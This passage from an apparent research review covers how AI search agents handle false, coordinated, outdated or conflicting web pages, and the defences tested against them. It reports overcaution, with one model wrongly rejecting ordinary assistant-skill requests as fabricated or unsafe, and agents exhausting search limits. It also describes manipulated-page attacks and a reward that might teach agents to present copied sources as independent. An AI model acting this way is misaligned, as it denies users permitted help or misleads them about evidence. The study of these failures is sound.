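In one condition, the documents were accurate but seemed to come from known misleading or fake news sites. Search-R1, a small open agent, answered 78% to 80% of questions correctly whether or not the sources looked trustworthy. Its answers were correct because the documents were accurate, but it would probably have relied on false ones from the same sites just as readily. GPT-5-mini behaved differently when the sources looked untrustworthy. At low reasoning effort, it declined to answer in 22.5% of runs, compared with 14.0% when the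 sources looked trustworthy. At high effort, it kept searching until it reached the limit of 100 tool calls in 62.7% of runs, compared with 32.0%.

Agents rejected irrelevant documents more easily than false ones that addressed the question. DR-Tulu, an open deep-research model, gave wrong answers in 33.8% of runs when all the documents were irrelevant and in 59.1% when they were relevant but false. All the systems tested were fairly small, and an agent that receives one document per search can't compare results side by side.

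### One false page or several

Chen and colleagues found that when manipulated sources seemed unrelated, Gemini 3 Flash failed in 39% of cases with one such source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Extra copies of a single source made almost no difference. The model apparently discounted copies but treated different-looking pages with a common origin as independent sources.

In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared separate pages with coordinated ones, which linked to one another and gave consistent details. Their agents answered requests for product recommendations, and the search results included pages about a fictional product. The table shows how often (in per cent) the agents recommended this product on two sets of requests.

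| Model | Requests | One page | Several separate pages | Coordinated pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 35.9 | 39.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 121 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 71.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 56.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 121 | 52.9 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 64 | 39.1 | 60.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 121 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 74.4 |

The coordinated pages had the highest rate in all six comparisons, but Ye and colleagues report no significance tests, and some of the gaps are small. For GPT-5.1 on the 64 requests, several separate pages led to only two more recommendations than one page, while the coordinated pages led to 18 more than the separate pages. For Qwen on the 121 requests, the coordinated pages led to only five more than the separate pages.

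Because the product was fictional, no accurate page could contradict the false ones. When an agent searched for the product by name, it found only pages from the same set. The experiment therefore shows how readily agents recommend an unknown product, but not whether an honest review would have stopped them.

In the deep-research study, additional documents had less effect on the open systems. The table shows failure or adoption rates, in per cent, by the number of false pages in each of the three studies. For GPT-5.1, the number of false pages includes only the supporting pages in a coordinated set, not its entry page.

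| System | One | Two | Three | Five or six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, in Chen and colleagues | 39 | 55 | 77 | not tested |
| Six open set-ups, in Zhu and colleagues | 54.7 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini Deep Research, in Zhu and colleagues | 27 | not stated | 54 | 50–56 |
| GPT-5.1 on 64 requests, in Ye and colleagues | 45.3 | not tested | 50.0 | 67.2 |

The kind of question may explain part of the difference. All the false documents for a research task supported the same conclusion with the same figures, so a second one added little new information. A product recommendation depends more on whether several reviewers seem to like the product. The kind of question doesn't explain why Gemini Deep Research responded so differently from the open systems, because they were given the same tasks.

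### Warnings, filters and checks

The easiest remedy is to warn the agent. Dong and colleagues added a reminder about unreliable websites to the prompt, but it had little effect. Chen and colleagues gave the agent more detailed instructions to examine its sources, compare them and watch for hidden instructions. The failure rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7.

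A filter can remove unreliable pages before the agent reads them. When Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a filter, it caught 44.2% of the unreliable pages and roughly halved the rate of harmful answers. Most of the pages it caught were barely disguised as reliable, so better disguised ones would probably get through more often.

Requiring the agent to search more reduced harmful answers. When GPT-4.1-mini was allowed up to three, six or nine searches, it gave harmful answers in about 74% of runs at each limit, because it usually stopped early. When it had to use all its searches, the rate fell to 49.9% with three, 43.7% with six and 36.7% with nine. This test favours repeated searching, since the false page appeared only in the first search's results. On the real web, later searches can return more bad pages.

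The number of searches is also a poor way to compare models. In the endorsement study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per case and failed in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and failed in 0.8%.

Zhu and colleagues used DeerFlow to try two remedies for research reports. The first was a prompt that told the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified, support important claims with primary or independent sources, and qualify or leave out the rest. In the second, another agent running on the same model checked the finished report by picking out the important claims and searching for evidence on each. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the others.

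| Remedy | Reports that adopted the false conclusion, range across three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Combining the remedies worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro, adoption was 62% with both and 57% and 58% with each alone. A gap of four or five reports in 100 could be chance. But the checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. A checker that uses different sources might do better, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test one.

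An agent can also be too suspicious. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. With ordinary search results, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten requests, and in eight it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. With manipulated results, Claude refused every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended an invented skill every time and supplied the command to install it. Claude made no false rejections when the requests concerned another assistant or ordinary developer tools. It also made none when the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw requests to read-only tasks, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, though it still usually gave no useful answer. The false rejections may be limited to high-stakes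 OpenClaw tasks.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an agent was cautious or misled. *DeepStress* therefore introduces a score that gives credit for declining when the evidence is bad. If ρ is the product of the shares of documents that were trustworthy, relevant and factual, an answer scores

The agent scores 1 if its answer is correct, 1 − ρ if it declines to answer or runs out of searches, and 0 if its answer is wrong or incomplete.

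Declining to answer earns as much as a correct answer when every document is false, but nothing when every document is good. In the conditions with the worst documents, Search-R1 answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini at high effort (35% against 27%) but scored much lower (0.37 against 0.96), because Search-R1 usually gave a wrong answer when it failed and GPT-5-mini hardly ever did. Agents that search until they run out of attempts can score well even though they use up the user's time and money without producing an answer.

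### True pages that answer a neighbouring question

A filter for false pages can't catch an accurate page that answers a different question, such as one with the correct motorcycle fare when the user asked about bicycles. Zhang, Huang and colleagues studied this failure in *Lazy Grounding* (August 2026) and named it after the agent's habit of not checking whether the evidence fits the question.

The researchers started with a question q, whose correct answer was a, and had a language model change one detail to produce a neighbouring question q′ with a different answer b. For example, q asked how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and q′ asked about 2023 (108). The researchers then wrote ten pages that answered q′ and ranked them together with the real search results to select the top ten. The agent still had to answer q, so if it gave b, it had used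 evidence for the wrong question.

On the Hong Kong question, Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model, answered 108, while Gemini 3 Flash answered 123. Another question was how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released from 2000 to 2009. The neighbouring pages covered 2001 to 2009, and GPT-5 mini gave the count for those years, two, instead of the correct answer, three. This time Tongyi identified the difference in dates, checked the list of albums and answered correctly.

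The researchers tested these three models on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with the extra pages and three times without. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was for Tongyi on xbench, a set of difficult search questions, where accuracy fell from 69.3% to 52.0% and the model gave the neighbouring answer in 27.0% of runs. In six of the 12 combinations, chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

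Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on xbench. The extra pages appeared in its search results as often as in Tongyi's, but in a sample of 100 runs each, Gemini opened one of them in two runs, while Tongyi did so in 74. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. One question asked for the hero of an old video game, and the extra pages gave the game's name, *Venture*. Gemini used the name as a clue and found the hero, Winky. Removing every page that answers a slightly different question would therefore also remove useful evidence.

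The ten extra pages focused more on the neighbouring question than most real pages would, and some were wrong. People who checked 40 of the neighbouring answers could confirm only 34, though none of the 40 correctly answered the original question. Ordinary websites do contain many pages that can mislead in the same way, such as those listing last year's fares.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt that told the agent to keep the original question's conditions fixed and to identify exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. On xbench, the prompt reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini gave the neighbouring answer from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the extra pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, because the prompt mostly replaced the neighbouring answer with other wrong answers. Without the extra pages, accuracy was 64.3%.

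One of Tongyi's runs suggests how this can happen. The agent had to find a chemical's PubChem identification number, and the neighbouring pages gave a molecular weight, 325.8. The agent recognised this as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and gave the identification number of the wrong chemical.

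## Reconciling sources that disagree

When two pages disagree, an agent has to work out why before it can answer. Suppose one page lists the bicycle fare to Saint Brannock as £8 and another as £11. If £8 is the single fare and £11 the return, both pages are right and the agent should report both fares. If the operator raised the fare this spring, the answer is £11. If a blogger typed £11 by mistake, the answer is £8. An agent that always chose the newer page, or the fare listed on more pages, would be right in some of these cases and wrong in others.

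### Five kinds of disagreement

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types and describes how a good answer should handle each. It uses 458 questions from existing sets that tend to produce conflicting results, with about nine Google results per question. Two annotators independently classified each case and settled their differences, then a third reviewed the result.

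| Type | Example question | What the agent should do | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer plainly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the answers, since all can be true | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the dispute neutrally | 115 |
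| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the most recent figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong page | 5 |

To separate complementary answers from real conflicts, the annotators asked whether one person could agree with all the pages at once. Answering that often requires reading more than a snippet. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates belong to different events in the company's history, such as the release of its first cars.

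The counts don't show how common each type is on the web, because the researchers chose questions likely to cause conflicts. The researchers suggest that misinformation was rare because search engines push down pages that contain it. But the scheme also can't detect a falsehood that every result repeats. For example, in a data void where all the pages come from one deceptive seller, the correct label would be "no conflict".

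When a question had a single correct answer, the models' responses included it 87% to 92% of the time. But across all questions, only 59% to 68% of responses handled the disagreement between sources in the way its type required. One response about *Prison Break* correctly stated that the season premiered on 4 April 2017, but also repeated another page's mistaken claim that it "was released" on 30 May. On contested questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on behaved as expected in only 36% of cases. Models typically gave only one side of these disputes or strongly favoured one.

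When Cattan and colleagues told the models the correct type of disagreement, the share of suitable responses rose by 24 percentage points on average. When the models had to predict the type before answering, the gain was only 9 points. Most of the models could therefore write a suitable answer when given the correct type.

### How well models identify the type

In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions to see whether simpler classifiers could do the job. These "decision models" choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each, instead of writing text.

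The 11 decision models identified the right type of conflict in 50.0% to 67.0% of cases, compared with 35% for always choosing "no conflict". Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the original study, scored 61.3%. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, but only 66.7% at its default setting, which uses more reasoning.

The decision models cost at most $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When each decision model sent the quarter of questions it was least confident about to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 8 of the 11 combinations showed no significant difference in accuracy from Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With only 406 questions, the test could have missed a drop in accuracy of a few percentage points.

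Splitting the choice into simple yes-or-no questions made every decision model less accurate. One model, Jev 1.13, tended to judge that opposing opinions could all be correct, so it labelled 89 of the 102 contested questions as complementary. Shuffling the search results also changed the predicted type for 5% to 42% of questions, depending on the decision model, and for 9% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

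The benchmark has so little misinformation that Khatri and colleagues added their own, taking 96 questions whose sources agreed and rewriting one result to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of these cases as misinformation, and the decision models labelled between 7% and 67%. Jev 1.13 had the highest rate but also labelled 18% of the unaltered versions as misinformation, compared with Gemini's 3%. Most of the decision models assigned a higher probability to misinformation when the false page was present, but not high enough to make it their first choice. A lower threshold might catch more of these pages.

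It is less clear how much a predicted type improves the final answer. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers without a type, with a type it had predicted, and with the correct type. One grading model rated 87.9% of answers suitable without a type, 91.6% with the predicted type and 95.3% with the correct type. A second grading model's figures were 91.1%, 89.7% and 96.8%. The correct type raised the score under both graders, but the predicted type raised it under the first and lowered it under the second.

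### Dates, memory and interests

After diagnosing the disagreement, an agent can weigh five signals, all of which can fail: each page's date, its publisher, the publisher's interest in the claim, the page's agreement with other pages, and its consistency with the model's own memory.

Khatri and colleagues found that the decision models hardly used dates to spot outdated pages. Removing every date, or adding each result's rank by age, made no significant difference to accuracy in any of 22 tests. The models apparently recognised old pages from their content, such as the words "former" and "as of", but a fare table from 2023 may contain no such words. Newer dates also don't settle a dispute over opinions or reveal a typing error, so favouring newer pages can't replace diagnosing why the sources disagree.

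An AI search agent can detect a false claim on a page if its model learned the correct fact in training. But if the model learned that a fare was £8 and the page lists £11, the agent can't determine from training alone whether the page is wrong or the fare has gone up.

A publisher's interest depends on the question. A ferry operator is the best source for its own fares but a poor one on whether the crossing is good value. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores each pair of query and page instead of giving each website a fixed score. The score ranks pages for review and doesn't estimate how likely a page is to be false. It also keeps the publisher's interest separate from whether the page supports the claim, because a page can fully support a claim and still belong to someone who profits from it.

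A developer can avoid some of these judgements by limiting the agent to trusted sites. But *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that a curated collection can't cover every question, while the open web has material of uneven quality on almost anything.

### Which sources models prefer

In January 2026, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert) tested how the type of source affects which claim a model chooses when two sources conflict. The claims were about fictional people, buildings, events and other things, so the models could not answer from their training data. The model saw 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in each pair described the same thing but differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values.

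The researchers first measured the probability that the model would choose A when neither table had a source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and measured it again. A model's source preference is the difference:

preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources).

If attributing A to a government agency and B to a social media user raises the probability of A from 50% to 60%, the model favours the agency by 10 percentage points. The researchers repeated every test with the tables in reverse order so that a habit of choosing the first table would not count as a preference.

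Across 13 open models, government sources ranked first overall and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

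This ranking is a reasonable default, but it can favor the wrong source. A government tourism site may still list last year's ferry fare, while a passenger who crossed yesterday posts a photograph of the new price list. The experiment can't show whether models make exceptions in such cases, because its two values were equally plausible and the sources had no special knowledge of the subject.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of items with equivalent content, changing only the source each item was attributed to. The sources were real news outlets, journals and online shops. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. Models chose papers attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the subject was health, but 19% when it was computer vision.

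Other preferences depended on how the prompt described the source. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. A model can therefore trust a real source less because it doesn't recognise the source's address. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor may also gain trust by using a similar name. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since. In a test with real news articles, the outlet influenced the models' choices more than the content did, and telling the models to ignore the outlet had little effect.

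Some developers build source preferences into the search instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a reliability weight for its type of source. On 120 health documents, this raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72. But those documents carried labels that identified the weak sources, and unreliable pages on the open web, such as a ticket reseller's, won't have such labels.

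*AuthorityBench* (2026) tests whether models can estimate a site's authority. Filtering documents by the models' estimates greatly improved the accuracy of answers on 120 queries. Showing the models a page's text made their estimates worse, perhaps because a poor site can imitate the style of a good one. The benchmark measures authority by PageRank, so a parish council's site, which few others link to, would score low even as a source for the council's own fares.

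### Repetition can outweigh the source

An agent can also count how many pages agree, but the count is only useful if the pages are independent sources. Schuster and colleagues tested three arrangements of one government source against social media sources. The table shows how far each arrangement shifted the models towards the social media claim, on average.

| Social media side | Shift, in percentage points |
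|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 33.9 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model came to favour the social media claim, but in the third, the models kept their preference for the government. They gave nearly as much weight to one user repeated twice as to two different users, and much less to two users who shared a table. They seem to have responded to how often the text appeared rather than to the number of people who made the claim.

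Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preferences. Most models also usually picked an answer when they could have said they couldn't decide. When the researchers added this option to conflicts between two sources, 11 of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 42%, and five gave it less than 2%.

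All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025 and had to choose an option without reasoning first. Newer agents may handle exact copies better. In the endorsement test described earlier, extra copies of one source hardly affected Gemini 3 Flash, but different-looking pages with a common origin still misled it.

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) checked 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed a correctness test, but 33.2% cited several pages that went back to the same original source, which made the support look stronger than it was. Another 12.5% ignored a conflict among the pages the assistant had found.

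### Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

A small calculation using Dempster's rule shows how much damage a copied page can do. The rule, part of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, combines sources that support different answers. Each source has a total weight of 1, divided between the answers and "unknown". The unknown share represents how little information the source provides and is not evidence against any answer.

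Suppose the operator's fare table supports answer A, £11, with 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unknown. A travel blog supports answer B, £8, with 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unknown. The rule multiplies every share from one source by every share from the other:

| | Blog: B, 0.6 | Blog: unknown, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: A, 0.8 | Conflict, 0.48 | A, 0.32 |
| Operator: unknown, 0.2 | B, 0.12 | Unknown, 0.08 |

The two answers can't both be right, so the rule discards the conflict of 0.48 and divides the other products by what remains, 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The result is

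A = 0.32 / 0.52 ≈ 0.62,
B = 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23,
unknown = 0.08 / 0.52 ≈ 0.15.

The agent should favour £11.

Now suppose a second blog copies the first, and the agent counts it as an independent source. Together, the two blogs leave only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 unknown and support B with 0.84. Combined with the operator's table, the products are 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.128 for A, 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.168 for B and 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032 for unknown. They add up to 0.328, and dividing by this total gives

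A ≈ 0.39, B ≈ 0.51, unknown ≈ 0.10.

The answer has changed to £8, although nobody has provided any new evidence about the fare. With another copy, B would reach about 0.75.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the pages are independent is wrong. If two bloggers had each paid £8 at the terminal this week, the second report would be a real reason to doubt the operator's table. If one blogger copied the other, the second page repeats any error in the first. An agent should therefore group pages by where their claim came from and count each group once. This is hard when a site rewrites the text without crediting the original. An unusual mistake shared by several pages can reveal copying, but a correct fare looks the same whether a blogger copied it or checked it.

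The rule can also hide how much the sources disagree. Suppose one page gives 0.99 support to a fare of £8 and 0.01 to £11, while another gives 0.99 to £18 and 0.01 to £11. The rule gives £11 a final share of 1 because it is the only fare with support from both pages, even though each page gave it very little. The rule discards the conflict between the pages, which is 0.9999. An agent that uses this rule should check the conflict as well as the result, and search further when the conflict is high.

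### How ERA uses the rule

*ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this calculation to train models on when to answer and when to decline. It compares the model's memory with the retrieved evidence, rather than comparing web pages with each other.

ERA adds two small components to a language model. One reads the question alone, and the other reads the question with the retrieved passages. Each estimates how much evidence there is that the passages support an answer ("supported") or don't ("unsupported"). With four underlying categories of evidence and a total amount E, the shares are

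belief in a category = its evidence / (E + 4), unknown = 4 / (E + 4).

If one component finds 16 units of evidence, all for "supported", it gives that option 16/20 = 0.8 and leaves 0.2 unknown. If the other finds 6 units, all for "unsupported", it gives that option 0.6 and leaves 0.4 unknown. These shares are the same as in the ferry example, so the conflict is again 0.48.

The conflict then determines how much a training example counts:

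weight = 1 + γ × conflict × (1 − unknown share of the retrieved evidence),

where γ is a setting that the developer chooses. If the second component is the one that reads the passages, the weight in this example is 1 + γ × 0.48 × 0.6. The model learns more from examples where memory and retrieval clearly disagree, and less when the retrieved evidence is itself uncertain. The two estimates may not be fully independent, however, because both come from the same language model.

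### Whether answers admit the conflict

An agent that can't settle a disagreement between sources can still tell the user about it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often answers fail to do so. The method splits an answer into separate claims. For each claim, a language model labels every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one source supports it and another contradicts it.

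The method produces two scores, and lower is better for both. The count score is the share of claims in conflict. The ratio score is the average, over all claims, of

contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources).

Suppose an answer about the ferry makes four claims. Two of them have no contradicting sources. One source supports the £8 fare and one contradicts it, giving a ratio of 0.5. One source supports the claim that cyclists must book and three contradict it, giving 0.75. The count score is 2/4 = 0.5, and the ratio score is (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.31. If the answer instead said that sources give the fare as either £8 or £11, both pages would support the claim and neither would contradict it.

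The researchers gave three models conflicting pages on 100 contested subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. About half the claims in the reports were in conflict, whatever the instructions:

| Model | No advice on conflict | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

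These figures probably make the detailed rules look less useful than they are. The sentence "one study found a benefit, another found none" may be fair to both sides, but the method can split it into two claims and mark each as in conflict. The scores also weight every source equally, so they suit contested subjects better than misinformation, where an answer that rightly ignores a conspiracy site gets a worse score.

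### Training models to weigh sources

Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to keep the same source preferences whether information appeared once or twice. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training greatly reduced the effect of repetition. When an unnamed source repeated a claim that contradicted a government agency's, the shift in the model's preference fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model also kept most of its original preference for the government over an unnamed source, at 21.5 points compared with 29.6 before.

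The training worked on types of source that were not in the training data. But it teaches the model to be consistent, not to judge sources correctly, so if the original model gives a source too much weight, the trained one probably will too.

Zhao and colleagues train for several parts of the task at once. They check each answer in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. An answer must cite a relevant page, have at least two supporting pages, and draw on independent original sources. It must then identify any conflict, describe the evidence fairly and, if the sources disagree, weigh their authority, age and consistency. Scores range from 1 for an answer that fails the first check to 7 for one that passes them all.

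Training a small model to apply these checks raised its agreement with the correct labels from 38.3% to 83.9%. Its scores then served as the reward for training Qwen3-8B to write better answers from fixed search results. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers to 512 questions, and the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of the improvement came from just citing relevant pages. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20, while the number that passed all the checks rose from 25 to 50, still under 10%. The reward didn't check whether an answer was true, so a false answer could score high if it was well sourced. And for some questions, all the retrieved pages go back to one source. An honest answer to such a question can't score above 3, and an agent that learns to seek higher scores might present copies as independent evidence.

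### Checking with a second pass

Models can correct some of their answers by re-examining the evidence. Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model answered from ten Google results, then listed the conflicts it found and answered again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 84.2% to 85.2% for GPT-4.1-mini. A prompt that only encouraged the model to pay more attention to the evidence produced about half of Gemini's gain and a quarter of GPT's.

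For Gemini, the check found conflicts behind 50 wrong answers and 171 correct ones. The second attempt corrected 37 of the wrong answers but made 5 of the correct ones wrong. In one of those 5, the model had correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. After the check, it answered that chewing gum is illegal, because several sources that seemed authoritative said so. A checker that trusts the majority of sources repeats their mistakes, much like the checker in the deep-research test that found the same false documents again.

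Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested checks for a harder case, in which only one page appears to contain an answer and that answer is wrong. In one passage, for example, he replaced the singer Tami Lynn with "Anne Archer". He put the altered passage among four others that didn't contain the answer and told three small models from 2024 and 2025 to abstain if they had too little information.

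When no passage contained an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of these answers repeated the false name. The instruction was to check whether there was enough information, and the false passage seemed to provide it. The models had no source that contradicted the passage, so the test shows the limits of the instruction more than a failure to follow it.

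Setiawan then had the models answer each question again without passages. If a model confidently gave a different answer from memory, the system abstained. This reduced the share of misleading questions that it answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but the system also rejected many correct answers. It would also reject a correct answer after a change such as a new ferry fare, because the model would confidently give the old fare from memory.

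In another version, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the remembered answer. This kept more of the correct answers but failed when the remembered answer and the false passage made the same error, because there was no contradiction to detect.

### The cost of abstaining

Any threshold for abstaining trades wrong answers against missing ones. Shin and colleagues compared ERA with several other methods on three sets of questions. In the simplest method shown here, a model estimates the probability that its own answer is true and declines if this is below a threshold. Divide-Then-Align is an earlier method that trains models to abstain. The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, were:

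| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Same, when only the passages held the answer | Unanswerable questions declined | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 20.9 | 12.8 | 52.1 | 39.9 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 13.3 | 3.6 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 29.4 |
| Divide-Then-Align | 43.6 | 31.9 | 47.6 | 56.6 |
| ERA | 62.2 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 71.5 |

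With the highest threshold, the system declined nearly every unanswerable question. But when the passages held an answer that the model didn't already know, the system almost never gave it, so it was also rejecting the good evidence that a search is supposed to provide.

ERA answered more questions correctly than Divide-Then-Align, and more of its refusals were justified. But it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions, and only 53% of its attempted answers were correct. Its results were better balanced with Llama 3.1 8B, where it declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 59.6% for Divide-Then-Align, and correctly answered 53.7% of the answerable ones, against 49.0%.

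A system can keep working on a question after an initial refusal. The one in *Sieve and Sage* (2026) first determines whether the evidence is missing or only mixed with misleading passages. It searches again in the first case and filters out the misleading passages in the second. Its largest gains were 69.4 percentage points in accuracy over models not trained to do this, and a doubling of speed over a version of Divide-Then-Align. In *From Facts to Conclusions*, a model similarly judges each document and analyses the conflict before it answers or refuses.

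How sure an agent should be depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above

c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.75 when a wrong answer is three times as bad. In the ferry example without the copied blog, £11 had a share of 0.62, and 0.15 was unknown. Since the unknown part could belong to either fare, the support for £11 lies between 0.62 and 0.77. That is enough for a passenger who wants a rough price. For someone about to buy forty non-refundable group tickets, the threshold of 0.75 falls inside the range, so the agent should give both fares and suggest calling the operator.

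## Error rates in current benchmarks and public assistants

Most experiments on search agents isolate one step, such as choosing between two conflicting pages. But a user who asks about the Saint Brannock bicycle fare gets an answer that depends on every step. Researchers have measured the errors of whole systems with benchmarks of difficult questions and with audits of public chatbots. The error rates they report range from 4% to well over half, largely because the tests use different questions and different definitions of an error.

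### SealQA's questions and how its makers chose them

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions for which a Google search returns either conflicting answers or no correct one. One question asks which award the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio most recently won together. Most search results feature their 2018 Turing Award because it is the best known, but the correct answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. Another question asks which two countries share the longest continuous border. GPT-5 treated the answer as settled and answered Canada and the United States without searching. The correct answer is Kazakhstan and Russia, because Alaska's border with Canada is separate from the rest.

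Six researchers spent eight months on the benchmark. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions, and the hardest 111 make up Seal-0. To select those 111, the team tested each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the smaller versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without search. They included a question in Seal-0 only if every model failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The OpenAI models used ChatGPT's own search. The other two models used FreshPrompt, which puts Google results in the prompt.

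| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, with search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| o3 | not tested | 14.4 | not tested | 32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because the researchers had removed every question it could answer. This filtering can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two equally good models each answer 80% of a large set correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers keep only the questions that the first model got wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 80%. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but filtering still lowers the scores of the models used for it relative to other models.

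### When search results lower the score

DeepSeek-R1's score on the Seal-Hard benchmark halved when it received search results. Its accuracy fell most on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%. On questions whose answers usually change within a year, it rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%. The search results apparently led the model away from correct answers it had learned in training.

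GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% on Seal-Hard without search, 14.6% with FreshPrompt and 20.5% with ChatGPT's own search. FreshPrompt failed to raise the score partly because it sends the question directly to Google, and the researchers wrote the questions to make such a search fail. Agents that write their own queries can avoid some of the bad results, although GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse with ChatGPT's search than without search.

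Some models also did worse on questions whose answers change quickly. With search, o3 correctly answered 39.2% of the questions whose answers never change and 17.2% of the fast-changing ones. GPT-5 scored 64.6% and 53.1%, a gap that could be due to chance because only 64 questions were fast-changing. GPT-5-mini did slightly better on the fast-changing ones.

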